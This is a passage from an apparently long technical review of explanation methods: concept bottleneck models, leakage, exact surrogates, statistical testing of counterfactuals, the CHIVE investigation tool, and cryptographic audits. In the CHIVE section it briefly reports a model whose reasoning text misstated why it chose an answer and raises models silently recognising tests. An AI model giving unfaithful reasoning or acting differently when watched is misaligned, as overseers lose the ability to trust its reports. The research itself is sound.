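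The number of neurons involved may be the greater obstacle. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse and predictable. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that were in use raised one Qwen model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A tool that shows only the few strongest neurons is therefore approximating again, and its developers would have to check what the neurons it doesn't show do after each edit.

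## Systems built so that the adjustable variable decides the output

Most of the tools described so far explain a system that has already been trained, so a control can fail because the system doesn't use the displayed variable. The alternative is to make that variable part of the computation. In the risk grade example, the developer would rewrite the decision code to use only the grade. Changing the grade from B to A by hand would then always turn a refusal into an approval. Having a small program carry out the last step of a checklist works similarly.

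### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models that people can understand directly whenever the stakes are high, as in criminal justice and healthcare. A black box is a model whose calculations are secret or too complicated for people to follow. Rudin thinks that explaining black boxes will probably perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. An explanation is wrong wherever it differs from the black box, and if it never differed, developers could use it instead of the black box.

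*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the field developed on low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive could be too many. During the 2018 California wildfires, for example, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, so the public couldn't check how the model calculated its figures. The paper questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and criticizes most people for never trying to build an interpretable model.

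The main objection to these systems is that they can be less accurate. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, agree that interpretable models are preferable where possible, but say that more complex models predict better in many situations. A single decision tree rarely competes with a large ensemble on a complex task. But many tasks have many models that are about equally accurate, so a developer can often choose a simple one with little loss of accuracy. Part of the gap also comes from standard training methods, which choose a tree's questions one at a time. In several studies, optimising the whole tree at once improved accuracy by a few percentage points.

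Another objection is that someone has to define and label the readable variables. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says that this takes extensive expert knowledge and labour. Language models can do the labelling, but they make errors, so the paper measures how uncertain each label is and uses that uncertainty in training. *AnyBottle* (2026) avoids labelling by discovering the variables automatically, and its models match or exceed the accuracy of the models they learn from. It does not check whether the evidence for each discovered variable is correct, and leaves that to future work.

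Some tasks also have inputs that people can't interpret individually. A doctor can't make sense of a rule about the brightness of one pixel in an x-ray the way a loan applicant can make sense of a rule about income. An interpretable model of images therefore needs understandable variables, not just pixel values.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a design that creates such variables. It has two parts:

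x → c → y

The first part of the model predicts named concepts from the input. For a knee x-ray, these might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part predicts the output, such as the severity of arthritis, from the concepts alone. A doctor who notices that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that concept, and the second part then recalculates the severity. In the knee x-ray experiment, correcting two concepts cut the model's error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

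If the second part uses only the concepts, each concept is a mediator, and the control shows the system's own response. The design doesn't explain how the first part derives the concepts from the image.

Corrections didn't help every version of the model. Koh and colleagues trained both parts of one version together, with little weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. They also found that models with similar accuracy on both the concepts and the final output could respond quite differently to corrections, so a developer has to test the effect of corrections directly.

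### Leakage through soft scores

One reason corrections can fail is leakage, where a concept's score contains information that doesn't belong to the concept. The model's second part usually receives a soft score, such as 0.6 or 0.9, instead of a yes or no, so the model can learn during training to encode other information in the exact value.

Suppose a loan model has one concept, "steady job", and approves anyone who scores at least 0.8 on it. It gives 0.9 to people with a steady job and no debts, 0.6 to people with a steady job and debts, and 0.1 to everyone else. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no. The model refuses a loan to an applicant with a steady job and debts, but approves it if the applicant "corrects" the score from 0.6 to 1. The applicant would naturally conclude that the model refused the loan because of uncertainty about their job, when the reason was their debts.

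*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model that predicts whether someone is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage like this doesn't reduce accuracy, so developers can easily miss it.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the hidden information in the loan example. Models that do this are called hard bottlenecks, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the rounding as an improvised limit on what can pass through. After rounding, a concept could carry extra information only by being wrong on some cases, and checking it against the true labels could catch those errors.

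Rounding lowers accuracy, though. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), hard bottlenecks started with far lower accuracy than models trained instead with a penalty on extra information in the scores. Hard bottlenecks improved much more slowly when only a few concepts were corrected, although they reached high accuracy once most were. The penalised models improved steadily with each group of corrections. These tests only replaced predictions with true values. Someone asking "what if" may also want to enter a false value, and a rise in accuracy is weak evidence of how the model would respond to that.

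### Side channels

A short list of concepts may leave out information the task needs. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that many developers therefore add a side channel, which carries more information from the input directly to the second part. The output then depends on both the concepts and information the user can't read.

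Suppose a model gives each case the score 2c + r(x) and approves the case if the score is at least 3. The concept c is 0 or 1, and r(x) is the side channel.

| r(x) | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 0 | Effect of changing c from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5, approved | 3, approved | None |
| 1.5 | 3.5, approved | 1.5, refused | Reverses the decision |
| 0.5 | 2.5, refused | 0.5, refused | None |

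The concept decides the outcome only when r(x) is at least 1 and below 3. Someone who sees only the concept and the decision can't tell whether a case is in that range. Displaying r(x) would let them tell, even though nobody could say what r(x) means.

The side channel may also contain a second copy of the concept. If the model wrongly detects a bone spur, the same mistake may have raised r(x). In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged, so the mistake would still affect the output. To counter this, the paper switches off the whole side channel at random during training, which encourages the model to rely on the concepts. A developer can also switch it off after training to get a prediction from the concepts alone.

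*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) instead presents a model that learns how the concepts and the side channel vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model adjusts the side channel to match. In the example, suppose r(x) tends to be 1 lower when c is 1 lower. Changing c from 1 to 0 would then also lower r(x) from 3 to 2, and the score would fall from 5 to 2, which reverses the decision. The paper reports better predictions than competing designs, with corrections that still work. This approach seems right for fixing a mistake, but it is less suitable for finding out what one concept does by itself, because the edit also changes the side channel, which the user can't see.

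*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats side channels that bypass the concepts as a direct route for leakage, but notes that restricting a model to its concepts can make its predictions substantially worse.

### Measuring leakage

A simple test is to keep only the concepts that are irrelevant to the task and see how well the model predicts the output. If it does better with its own scores for those concepts than with their true values, the scores must contain information about something other than the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* extends this test to the whole bottleneck by adding the concepts one at a time, least relevant first, and averaging how much better the model does with its own scores than with the true values.

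Other measures use mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For a concept with true value C and predicted score Ĉ,

leakage = I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)

where Y is the output label. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, developed a measure of this general kind and found that its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate. They tested it mostly on synthetic data.

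A low leakage score doesn't show that changing a concept will change the model's output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the average leakage per concept for four designs, using one training run of each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and the worst design scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so changing those concepts would not change the prediction.

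### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs built a language model with a concept layer, Steerling-8B, which it describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Just before the output, the model has a vector h from which it calculates a score for every token it could write. Steerling splits this vector into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, and u is the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever is left over. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position. The output layer is linear, so the score of a token y is also a sum of three parts:

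score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the output layer's vector for that token. If a user lowers one concept's weight at this last step, simple arithmetic gives the exact change in every score. But the model writes a different token only if the change gives another token the highest score. The unnamed concepts and the residual therefore play the same role as r(x).

Guide Labs measures how much of the output goes through concepts by adding up the absolute sizes of the three parts and calculating the share that comes from k and u. This share was 85% after the main training and 89% after the model learned to follow instructions, so about 11% still bypassed every concept, named or unnamed. The share that bypasses the named concepts could be much larger. If k, u and the third part had sizes 1, 7 and 1, the measure would be 89%, although the named concepts supplied only a ninth of the total.

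Removing the residual would automatically raise the measure to 100%. Guide Labs tried this on a smaller model but kept the residual because accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guide Labs' measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training. If an unnamed concept duplicates "sports", switching off the named "sports" concept will leave some of its effect in place.

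Steering Steerling worked poorly at first. Guide Labs added a concept's vector at several earlier layers, so that the change could affect more of the computation, and another language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2. Steered text scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Less common concepts were especially hard to steer, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributes this to the lack of such edits in the model's training. After further training that included them, steering scored 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. That quality score was still well below the 1.59 that prompting had achieved earlier.

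Steerling provides some evidence on the accuracy objection. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other models of similar size averaged about 58% but used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding the concept layer didn't grow with scale. But none of these models is close to the current frontier. The concept layer is also at the end of the network, so it doesn't show how the earlier layers produced the concepts.

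### Exact surrogates

A developer who already has an accurate black box can sometimes replace it with an exact surrogate, a readable model that provably gives the same output on every possible input. The surrogates described earlier only approximate the original.

Suppose a forest of three small trees decides on loans by majority vote, with amounts in thousands. The first tree votes yes if income is at least 40, the second if savings are at least 20, and the third if income is at least 30. A single tree can make the same decisions by approving if income is at least 40, refusing if it is below 30, and otherwise approving only if savings are at least 20. An applicant with an income of 36 and savings of 18 needs another 4 of income or another 2 of savings to be approved. Both counterfactuals are certain to be true of the forest because the single tree always gives the same decision.

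*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. A forest's thresholds divide the possible inputs into cells, and every input in a cell gets the same output. Here, three ranges of income and two of savings make six cells. The algorithm splits the input space into smaller and smaller regions until each has a single output, and it reuses its results for regions it has already solved. But the number of cells grows very quickly. Ten inputs with five thresholds each make 6¹⁰ cells, or about 60 million. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is just checking that a given tree matches the forest.

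Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep, on six datasets with 7 to 17 inputs. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves, or endpoints, took under a second on a credit dataset and about 23 minutes on a breast cancer dataset. The resulting trees averaged 39 leaves for the credit data, which a patient person could read, and 890 for the breast cancer data. A faster version of the method keeps the guarantee but may return a larger tree. It took less than a minute on a dataset with 50 inputs.

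They also tried pruning the branches that no training case reached. This cut the average tree from 567 leaves to 33, while average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. That supports Rudin's view that a simple model can often match a complicated one, although these forests were small. But after pruning, the guarantee no longer holds for combinations of inputs missing from the training data, and a "what if" edit often creates such a combination.

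Vidal and Ferry describe other exact methods. One removes trees from an ensemble and reweights the rest. A solver then searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble gives a different answer from the original. If it finds one, the method adds that input as a constraint and tries again, until no such input exists. Later versions guarantee equality only for realistic inputs, or only where the original ensemble is confident, so they can remove more trees. A tool that uses one of these later versions would have to check that an edited case is still covered by the guarantee.

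In ReLU networks, a solver can identify units that are always off or always on and simplify them without changing any output. These methods are hard to apply to networks as large as modern ones, and the simplified version is still a neural network, so it may be no easier to read.

The single tree gives the same output as the forest for every input, but the two can respond differently to edits to intermediate steps. Take an applicant with an income of 45 and savings of 10. Two of the forest's three trees, including the last, vote yes, so the forest approves the loan. If someone changes the last tree's vote to no, the forest refuses it. The single tree approves anyone with an income of at least 40 without checking whether it is at least 30, so changing the result of that check has no effect. The single tree is therefore behaviourally faithful to the forest but not mechanistically faithful.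 If the bank replaces the forest with the single tree, the tree's steps become the system's steps, and users can edit those too.

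## Testing a counterfactual against the real system

The single tree that provably matches a forest needs no testing, but most explanations have no such proof. Anyone who can still run the system can make the change an explanation describes and check whether the output changes as predicted. If a classifier always gives the same output for the same input, one run of each case is enough. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single run can easily seem to confirm a false explanation. Testing an explanation on the cases that suggested it, as people tend to do, can have the same result.

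### A test procedure

Suppose a language model rates a patient as high risk, and an explanation says this is because the notes call him a smoker. A fair test has five steps:

1. Write down the exact edit, how to measure the output, and the predicted change. Here, deleting "smoker" should at least halve the share of high-risk ratings.
2. Make the edit in the deployed system, with its usual instructions and settings, in a new conversation.
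3. Run the original notes and the edited notes many times each, and compare the rates.
4. Do the same with an irrelevant edit of similar size, and with an edit already known to change the rating.
5. Repeat the test on edits that nobody used to build the explanation, including combinations.

Writing the prediction down first stops the tester from counting any change as a success. Predicting the specific new answer makes the test stricter, as the flip-to-target criterion does for reasoning steps. Running the second test in a new conversation keeps the model's first answer from influencing its second.

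Invented results for 100 runs of each version show what the extra edits in step 4 add:

| Version of the notes | High-risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| "Smoker" deleted | 35 |
| "Left-handed" deleted | 78 |
| Symptoms replaced with a healthy patient's | 4 |

These results support the explanation. If deleting "left-handed" had also cut the ratings to 35, the model might be reacting to any deletion. If the healthy patient had still received 80 high-risk ratings, the edits probably weren't reaching the model, or the software was misreading its answers. In either case, an unchanged rating after deleting "smoker" would not show whether the model uses that word.

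Facts need to be deleted in combination as well as singly, because one fact can stand in for another. If the notes also say "20 cigarettes a day", deleting either phrase alone may leave the rating unchanged, and a tester who tried only single deletions would wrongly conclude that smoking was irrelevant. Ten facts, each kept or deleted, give 1,024 combinations, so the tester will usually have to pick some at random. As in the loan example, the final score should count only edits that change the output or that the explanation says will change it.

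### How many runs a test needs

When the output varies, an edit changes a rate, and the tester has to distinguish a real change from luck. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of seeing a change where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. If the rate is p₁ before the edit and p₂ after it, the number of runs needed in each setting is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

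The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 60%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs each of the original and edited prompts.

| Rate before the edit | Rate after the edit | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

With only 30 runs per setting, a tester would detect the rise from 50% to 60% about 12% of the time. Even if both versions score 50% in 30 runs each, their true rates could still differ by up to 25 percentage points.

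Large effects need far fewer runs. If a behaviour appears in 26 of 30 responses before an edit and 1 of 30 after it, no more runs are needed, because chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in ten billion tests. Even five runs per setting would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

These figures assume that the tester chose the edit in advance. Someone who tries 20 irrelevant edits at the 5% significance level can expect one of them to look effective. The tester can correct for this by running the promising edits again and judging them only on the new runs.

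### LLM Analyzer

Some tools answer "what if" questions by running the model. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents one called LLM Analyzer. The user enters a prompt and a yes-or-no test for the response, such as whether it names a particular drug. The tool splits the prompt into phrases that it can remove without breaking the grammar. In "pain in the neck", for example, it keeps "in" and "neck" together. It removes many combinations of phrases, or replaces a phrase with one the user supplies, and runs the model five times on each edited prompt. In a check on 5,000 sentences, about 97% of the edited versions had no new grammatical errors.

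In one example, an exam question describes a pregnant woman with a urinary infection, and GPT-3.5 correctly recommended nitrofurantoin. The model usually chose that drug when the prompt included both "burning upon urination" and "at 22 weeks gestation", but in 20 edited prompts it chose the drug less than half the time. Cheng and colleagues then changed 22 weeks to 38, when doctors should avoid the drug. GPT-3.5 recommended it less often, but still did so most of the time for some versions of the prompt.

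Five runs provide little information about any single edited prompt. If the model chooses the drug 80% of the time, about 6% of prompts will show it in two or fewer of five runs, so some of the 20 exceptions may be due to chance. Even a drop from four of five runs on one prompt to one of five on another isn't statistically significant. The tool's grouping feature is more reliable because it combines the runs of all the prompts that contain a given phrase.

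In a user study, eight people rated the tool 4.6 out of 5 for exploring "what if" questions, but about 3.7 for explaining why the model gave an answer or what would keep the answer the same. These ratings measure how useful the tool seemed, so people could rate it highly and still draw wrong conclusions about GPT-3.5.

### Counterfactuals for outputs that vary

For open-ended text, even "a different output" needs a definition. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) asked the language model GPT-2 for "a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative in tone but some were positive, so one cannot say that removing "horrible" turns a negative story into a positive one. Removing it did move the average tone from negative to positive.

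They therefore define a prompt-counterfactual explanation as a smallest set of words or sentences whose removal moves a score, calculated over many outputs, past a chosen threshold. Their algorithm replaces each word in turn with underscores, runs the model again and has a classifier score the outputs. It then tries combinations of words that had too little effect alone. The explanation depends on the choice of score. A user who wanted almost no negative stories would get a different explanation for the dog prompt, or none, because GPT-2 still wrote many negative stories without "horrible".

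In a test on political bias, a small model called OLMo wrote 10 news stories from each version of a headline. One headline was "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". The classifier labelled 8 of the 10 stories right-leaning. Masking "Trump" with underscores cut this to none, but masking "to" cut it to one. The word "to" has no obvious political slant, so masking any word may change what OLMo writes, perhaps because the underscores make the headline look like an exercise. Comparison with an irrelevant edit, such as adding underscores without hiding a word, would help test this.

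Smaller drops could be due to chance. The threshold in this test was 5 out of 10, so if a headline's true rate is 70%, masking a word that has no effect will still give a score below the threshold about 5% of the time. For a headline with ten such words, the chance of at least one false explanation is about 38%. Goethals and colleagues used 100 runs to study toxic outputs, which are much rarer, but one prompt's rate fell only from 6 in 100 to 1 in 100. A gap that large occurs by chance more than one time in ten, and searching across many words makes it more likely that at least one will show such a gap.

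Goethals and colleagues also checked whether their explanations applied to new headlines, which is better evidence. They took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency, and found 100 unused headlines that were rich in those words. OLMo's stories for these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", cut the rate to 31.4%. The difference from random headlines could reflect the headlines' topics. Using synonyms mostly keeps the topic the same, but they did not test the effect of replacing other words with synonyms.

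A similar experiment on stories did include that comparison. The original prompts had an average negativity score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered it to 0.28, while paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing in general, although nearly a third of the randomly chosen sentences were also named in the explanations.

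### CHIVE

Both tools wait for a user to choose a prompt and a behaviour. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in August 2026, finds strange behaviour by itself and then runs experiments to explain it. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** CHIVE runs the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 responses to each.
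2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent carries out 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes.
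4. **Verify.** A separate judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and this type of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30.

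The agent's other edits narrowed down the cause:

| Edit | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Remove the rest of the program | 93% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Use "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% |

Removing the surrounding program, which serves as the irrelevant edit, made little difference. Renaming either parameter alone nearly eliminated the mistake, so the mistake depends mainly on the two names appearing together. The written explanation lists a reluctance to point out bugs as a "refuted" cause, but the measurements don't support this, because asking for bugs halved how often the mistake occurred.

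Karvonen and colleagues therefore use the experiments, not the explanations, as ground truth. They turn the experiments into claims that a given edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and anything in between is discarded. These margins allow for sampling error but don't rule out every mistake. If an edit really lowers a rate from 80% to 50%, then with 30 runs per setting the measured change will reach 50 points about one time in twenty.

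They also filter the claims for quality. One filter removes edits that changed several things at once. Another gives a description of the edit to a new agent, which makes the edit in its own way and checks that the result is the same. About 90% of claims pass this second check. It is especially relevant to "what if" controls because users will word an edit differently from the developers. The filters reduced Gemma's 4,433 claims to 1,294, mostly by removing vague causes.

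An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for Claude, not counting running the model under study. Investigators such as Qwen3.5 397B cost less than a tenth as much. At these prices, a developer can afford to test a sample of a tool's explanations before release. The main risk of using a weaker investigator is missing interesting behaviour, since the labels come from measured rates.

CHIVE can also detect misleading reasoning text. Qwen3 8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its reasoning text described the show as having been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

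### Predicting the result without running it

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether tools that read activations help predict the effect of an edit. Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could use one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

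None of the tools helped Claude tell true claims from false ones. The score is the chance that Claude would give a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. For claims about Gemma, it was 0.814 when Claude had only the conversation and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it also had a tool. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and the natural language autoencoder lowered Gemini's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

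The tools' outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. For the natural language autoencoder, only 3 of 479 true claims came with a statement that one caused the other. Some outputs were misleading. In one test, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals without being told which streamer, and it filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Claude wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

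The tools might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody would think of. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed a cause, including the English prompt that Claude answered in Russian. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

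Training on measured outcomes worked better. After training on about 40,000 claims each about their own behaviour, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B both became much better at judging new claims, including claims from a different source of prompts. The improvement carried over to a task that wasn't in the training, where users had added their own opinion about who was at fault in a dispute. Before training, the smaller model always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it correctly predicted 82% of the changes and wrongly predicted a change in 9% of the other cases. The larger model correctly predicted only 11% of the changes after training, up from 0%.

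This doesn't seem to be self-knowledge, because a Llama model trained on the claims about Qwen3 8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true the other way round. The trained models also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the conversation. Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

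The comparison excluded tools that intervene on the prompt or the activations, because using one would amount to running the experiment or come close to it. The result is therefore not evidence against activation patching or steering. CHIVE also tests claims about behaviour, not the computation behind it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model doesn't need a prediction. Their result matters more for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test. There is less reason to trust the tools on such questions if they don't help with ones that researchers can check.

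### Explanations that fit equally well, or fit anything

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks have similar problems, some with deeper causes.

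Because the paper treats explanations as surrogates for answering causal questions, it can define an explanation's error:

L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(the system's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here e is the explanation, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. For a "what if" control, the questions are the edits users can make. If incompatible explanations have the same error, more data about those questions won't show which explanation is right.

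The paper's smallest example is a system that copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal values, A and B. It outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Three explanations of the output are that it depends only on A, only on B, or on both:

| Question | System | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, no edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, no edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
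| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the output correctly for every input. Preferring the simplest doesn't help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple and both are wrong. Editing A and B shows that the output depends on both. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, so it's worth testing edits that a tool's developers didn't anticipate.

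The paper also recommends running the same method on copies of the network with random weights, which never learned the task. If k of the B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). Twenty copies are enough to reach the 5% level if the trained network outscores all of them.

In one test, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Random layers also pass on information about the words, which a probe can use. For parts of speech, only probes at the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The same comparison would be useful for TalkTuner's probes.

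The paper calls this "a low bar". An explanation that does as well on a random network as on the trained one shows nothing about what the trained network learned, but even an explanation that does better on the trained network may still be wrong about the effect of an edit.

### Systems that nobody can rerun

A loan applicant usually can't run the bank's model, and a year later the bank may not be able to either.

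When a company updates or retires a system, it can keep old explanations testable by saving a version that still runs. For a language model, that means saving the weights, the instructions, the sampling settings and any documents the model used. A log of past inputs and outputs is much less useful, because it allows only a test of factual agreement. Testing an old explanation on the new version is unreliable, because equally accurate models often have different counterfactuals.

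An auditor who can submit edited cases to a secret system can follow the whole test procedure without seeing the weights. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that individual customers can't realistically do this, because it takes many queries and the burden falls on them. A dishonest company could also use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or change the model after the audit.

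Cryptography can prevent this kind of substitution. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The commitment doesn't reveal the weights, but the company can't later claim that it was calculated from different ones. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else about the model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that companies could answer auditors by computing the requested result privately and releasing it with a proof.

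ExpProof applies this to LIME. For each customer, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. Several parts of LIME need checking:

- The bank could choose artificial cases that make it look good, so the random numbers that generate them combine a secret value the bank fixed in advance with one from the customer.
- The proof confirms the model's output on each artificial case.
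- Fitting the linear model again inside the proof would be slow, so the proof instead confirms that the bank's solution is within a small margin of the best one.

With 300 artificial cases, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer could check it in about 0.12 seconds. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the forests had five or six trees.

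Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows the bank ran LIME correctly, not that LIME is right about the model. The proof also doesn't stop a bank from training a biased model so that its explanations look unbiased. They suggest that preventing this would take a proof of training. Such a proof, which *ZKBoost* (2026) provides for XGBoost models, shows that the model came from a committed dataset through a stated procedure, but a bank could still start with biased data.

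For a counterfactual, the bank could prove the simpler and more useful claim that the committed model refuses the applicant as they are and approves them with the stated change. This takes two runs of the model instead of 300, and would guarantee that the counterfactual holds for that model. Proving that no smaller change would work is much harder. One ExpProof variant, BorderLIME, already searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision and proves that it followed the search procedure. The proof takes almost five minutes. The bank then uses this case only as the starting point for LIME, but it could show the case to the applicant directly.

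Companies can also prove that a secret model is accurate or fair on a given test dataset, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains. Such a proof doesn't cover "what if" edits that create cases outside that dataset.

Some counterfactuals concern the training data, such as what a model would have predicted if its developer had left out one hospital's records. Checking these by brute force means retraining the model many times. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a protocol in which an untrusted company does most of the computation and a checker retrains only a limited number of models. That number grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error the checker will accept, and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Halving the error takes about four times as many retrainings, so even this protocol would require a lot of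 computation for a large language model.

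## Labelling approximate counterfactuals: what users infer and what the law requires

Most people who use a "what if" control cannot test its answers, but they still have to decide how far to trust them. A developer could use a label to tell them where an answer came from and how often such answers have matched what the system does. How much users need the label depends partly on what they infer from being able to move the control.

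### What a movable control does to people

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a classifier better when they control how its counterfactuals are generated. The 64 participants in Karlsruhe were mostly in their early twenties and studied technical subjects. Each spent 30 minutes with a random forest that took five numbers and gave a yes-or-no output. The numbers were labelled only A to E so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The output depended on A, B and C but not on D and E, which were related to each other.

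Participants picked one of ten cases and clicked a button to see ten small changes that would each reverse the output. A slider for each number could make the search more or less likely to change that number, or exclude it. One group set the sliders themselves. For a second group, the software set them at random before each search, and a third group couldn't use them. Everyone could ask for new counterfactuals as often as they liked, so that the groups had access to similar information.

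| Average result | No control | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

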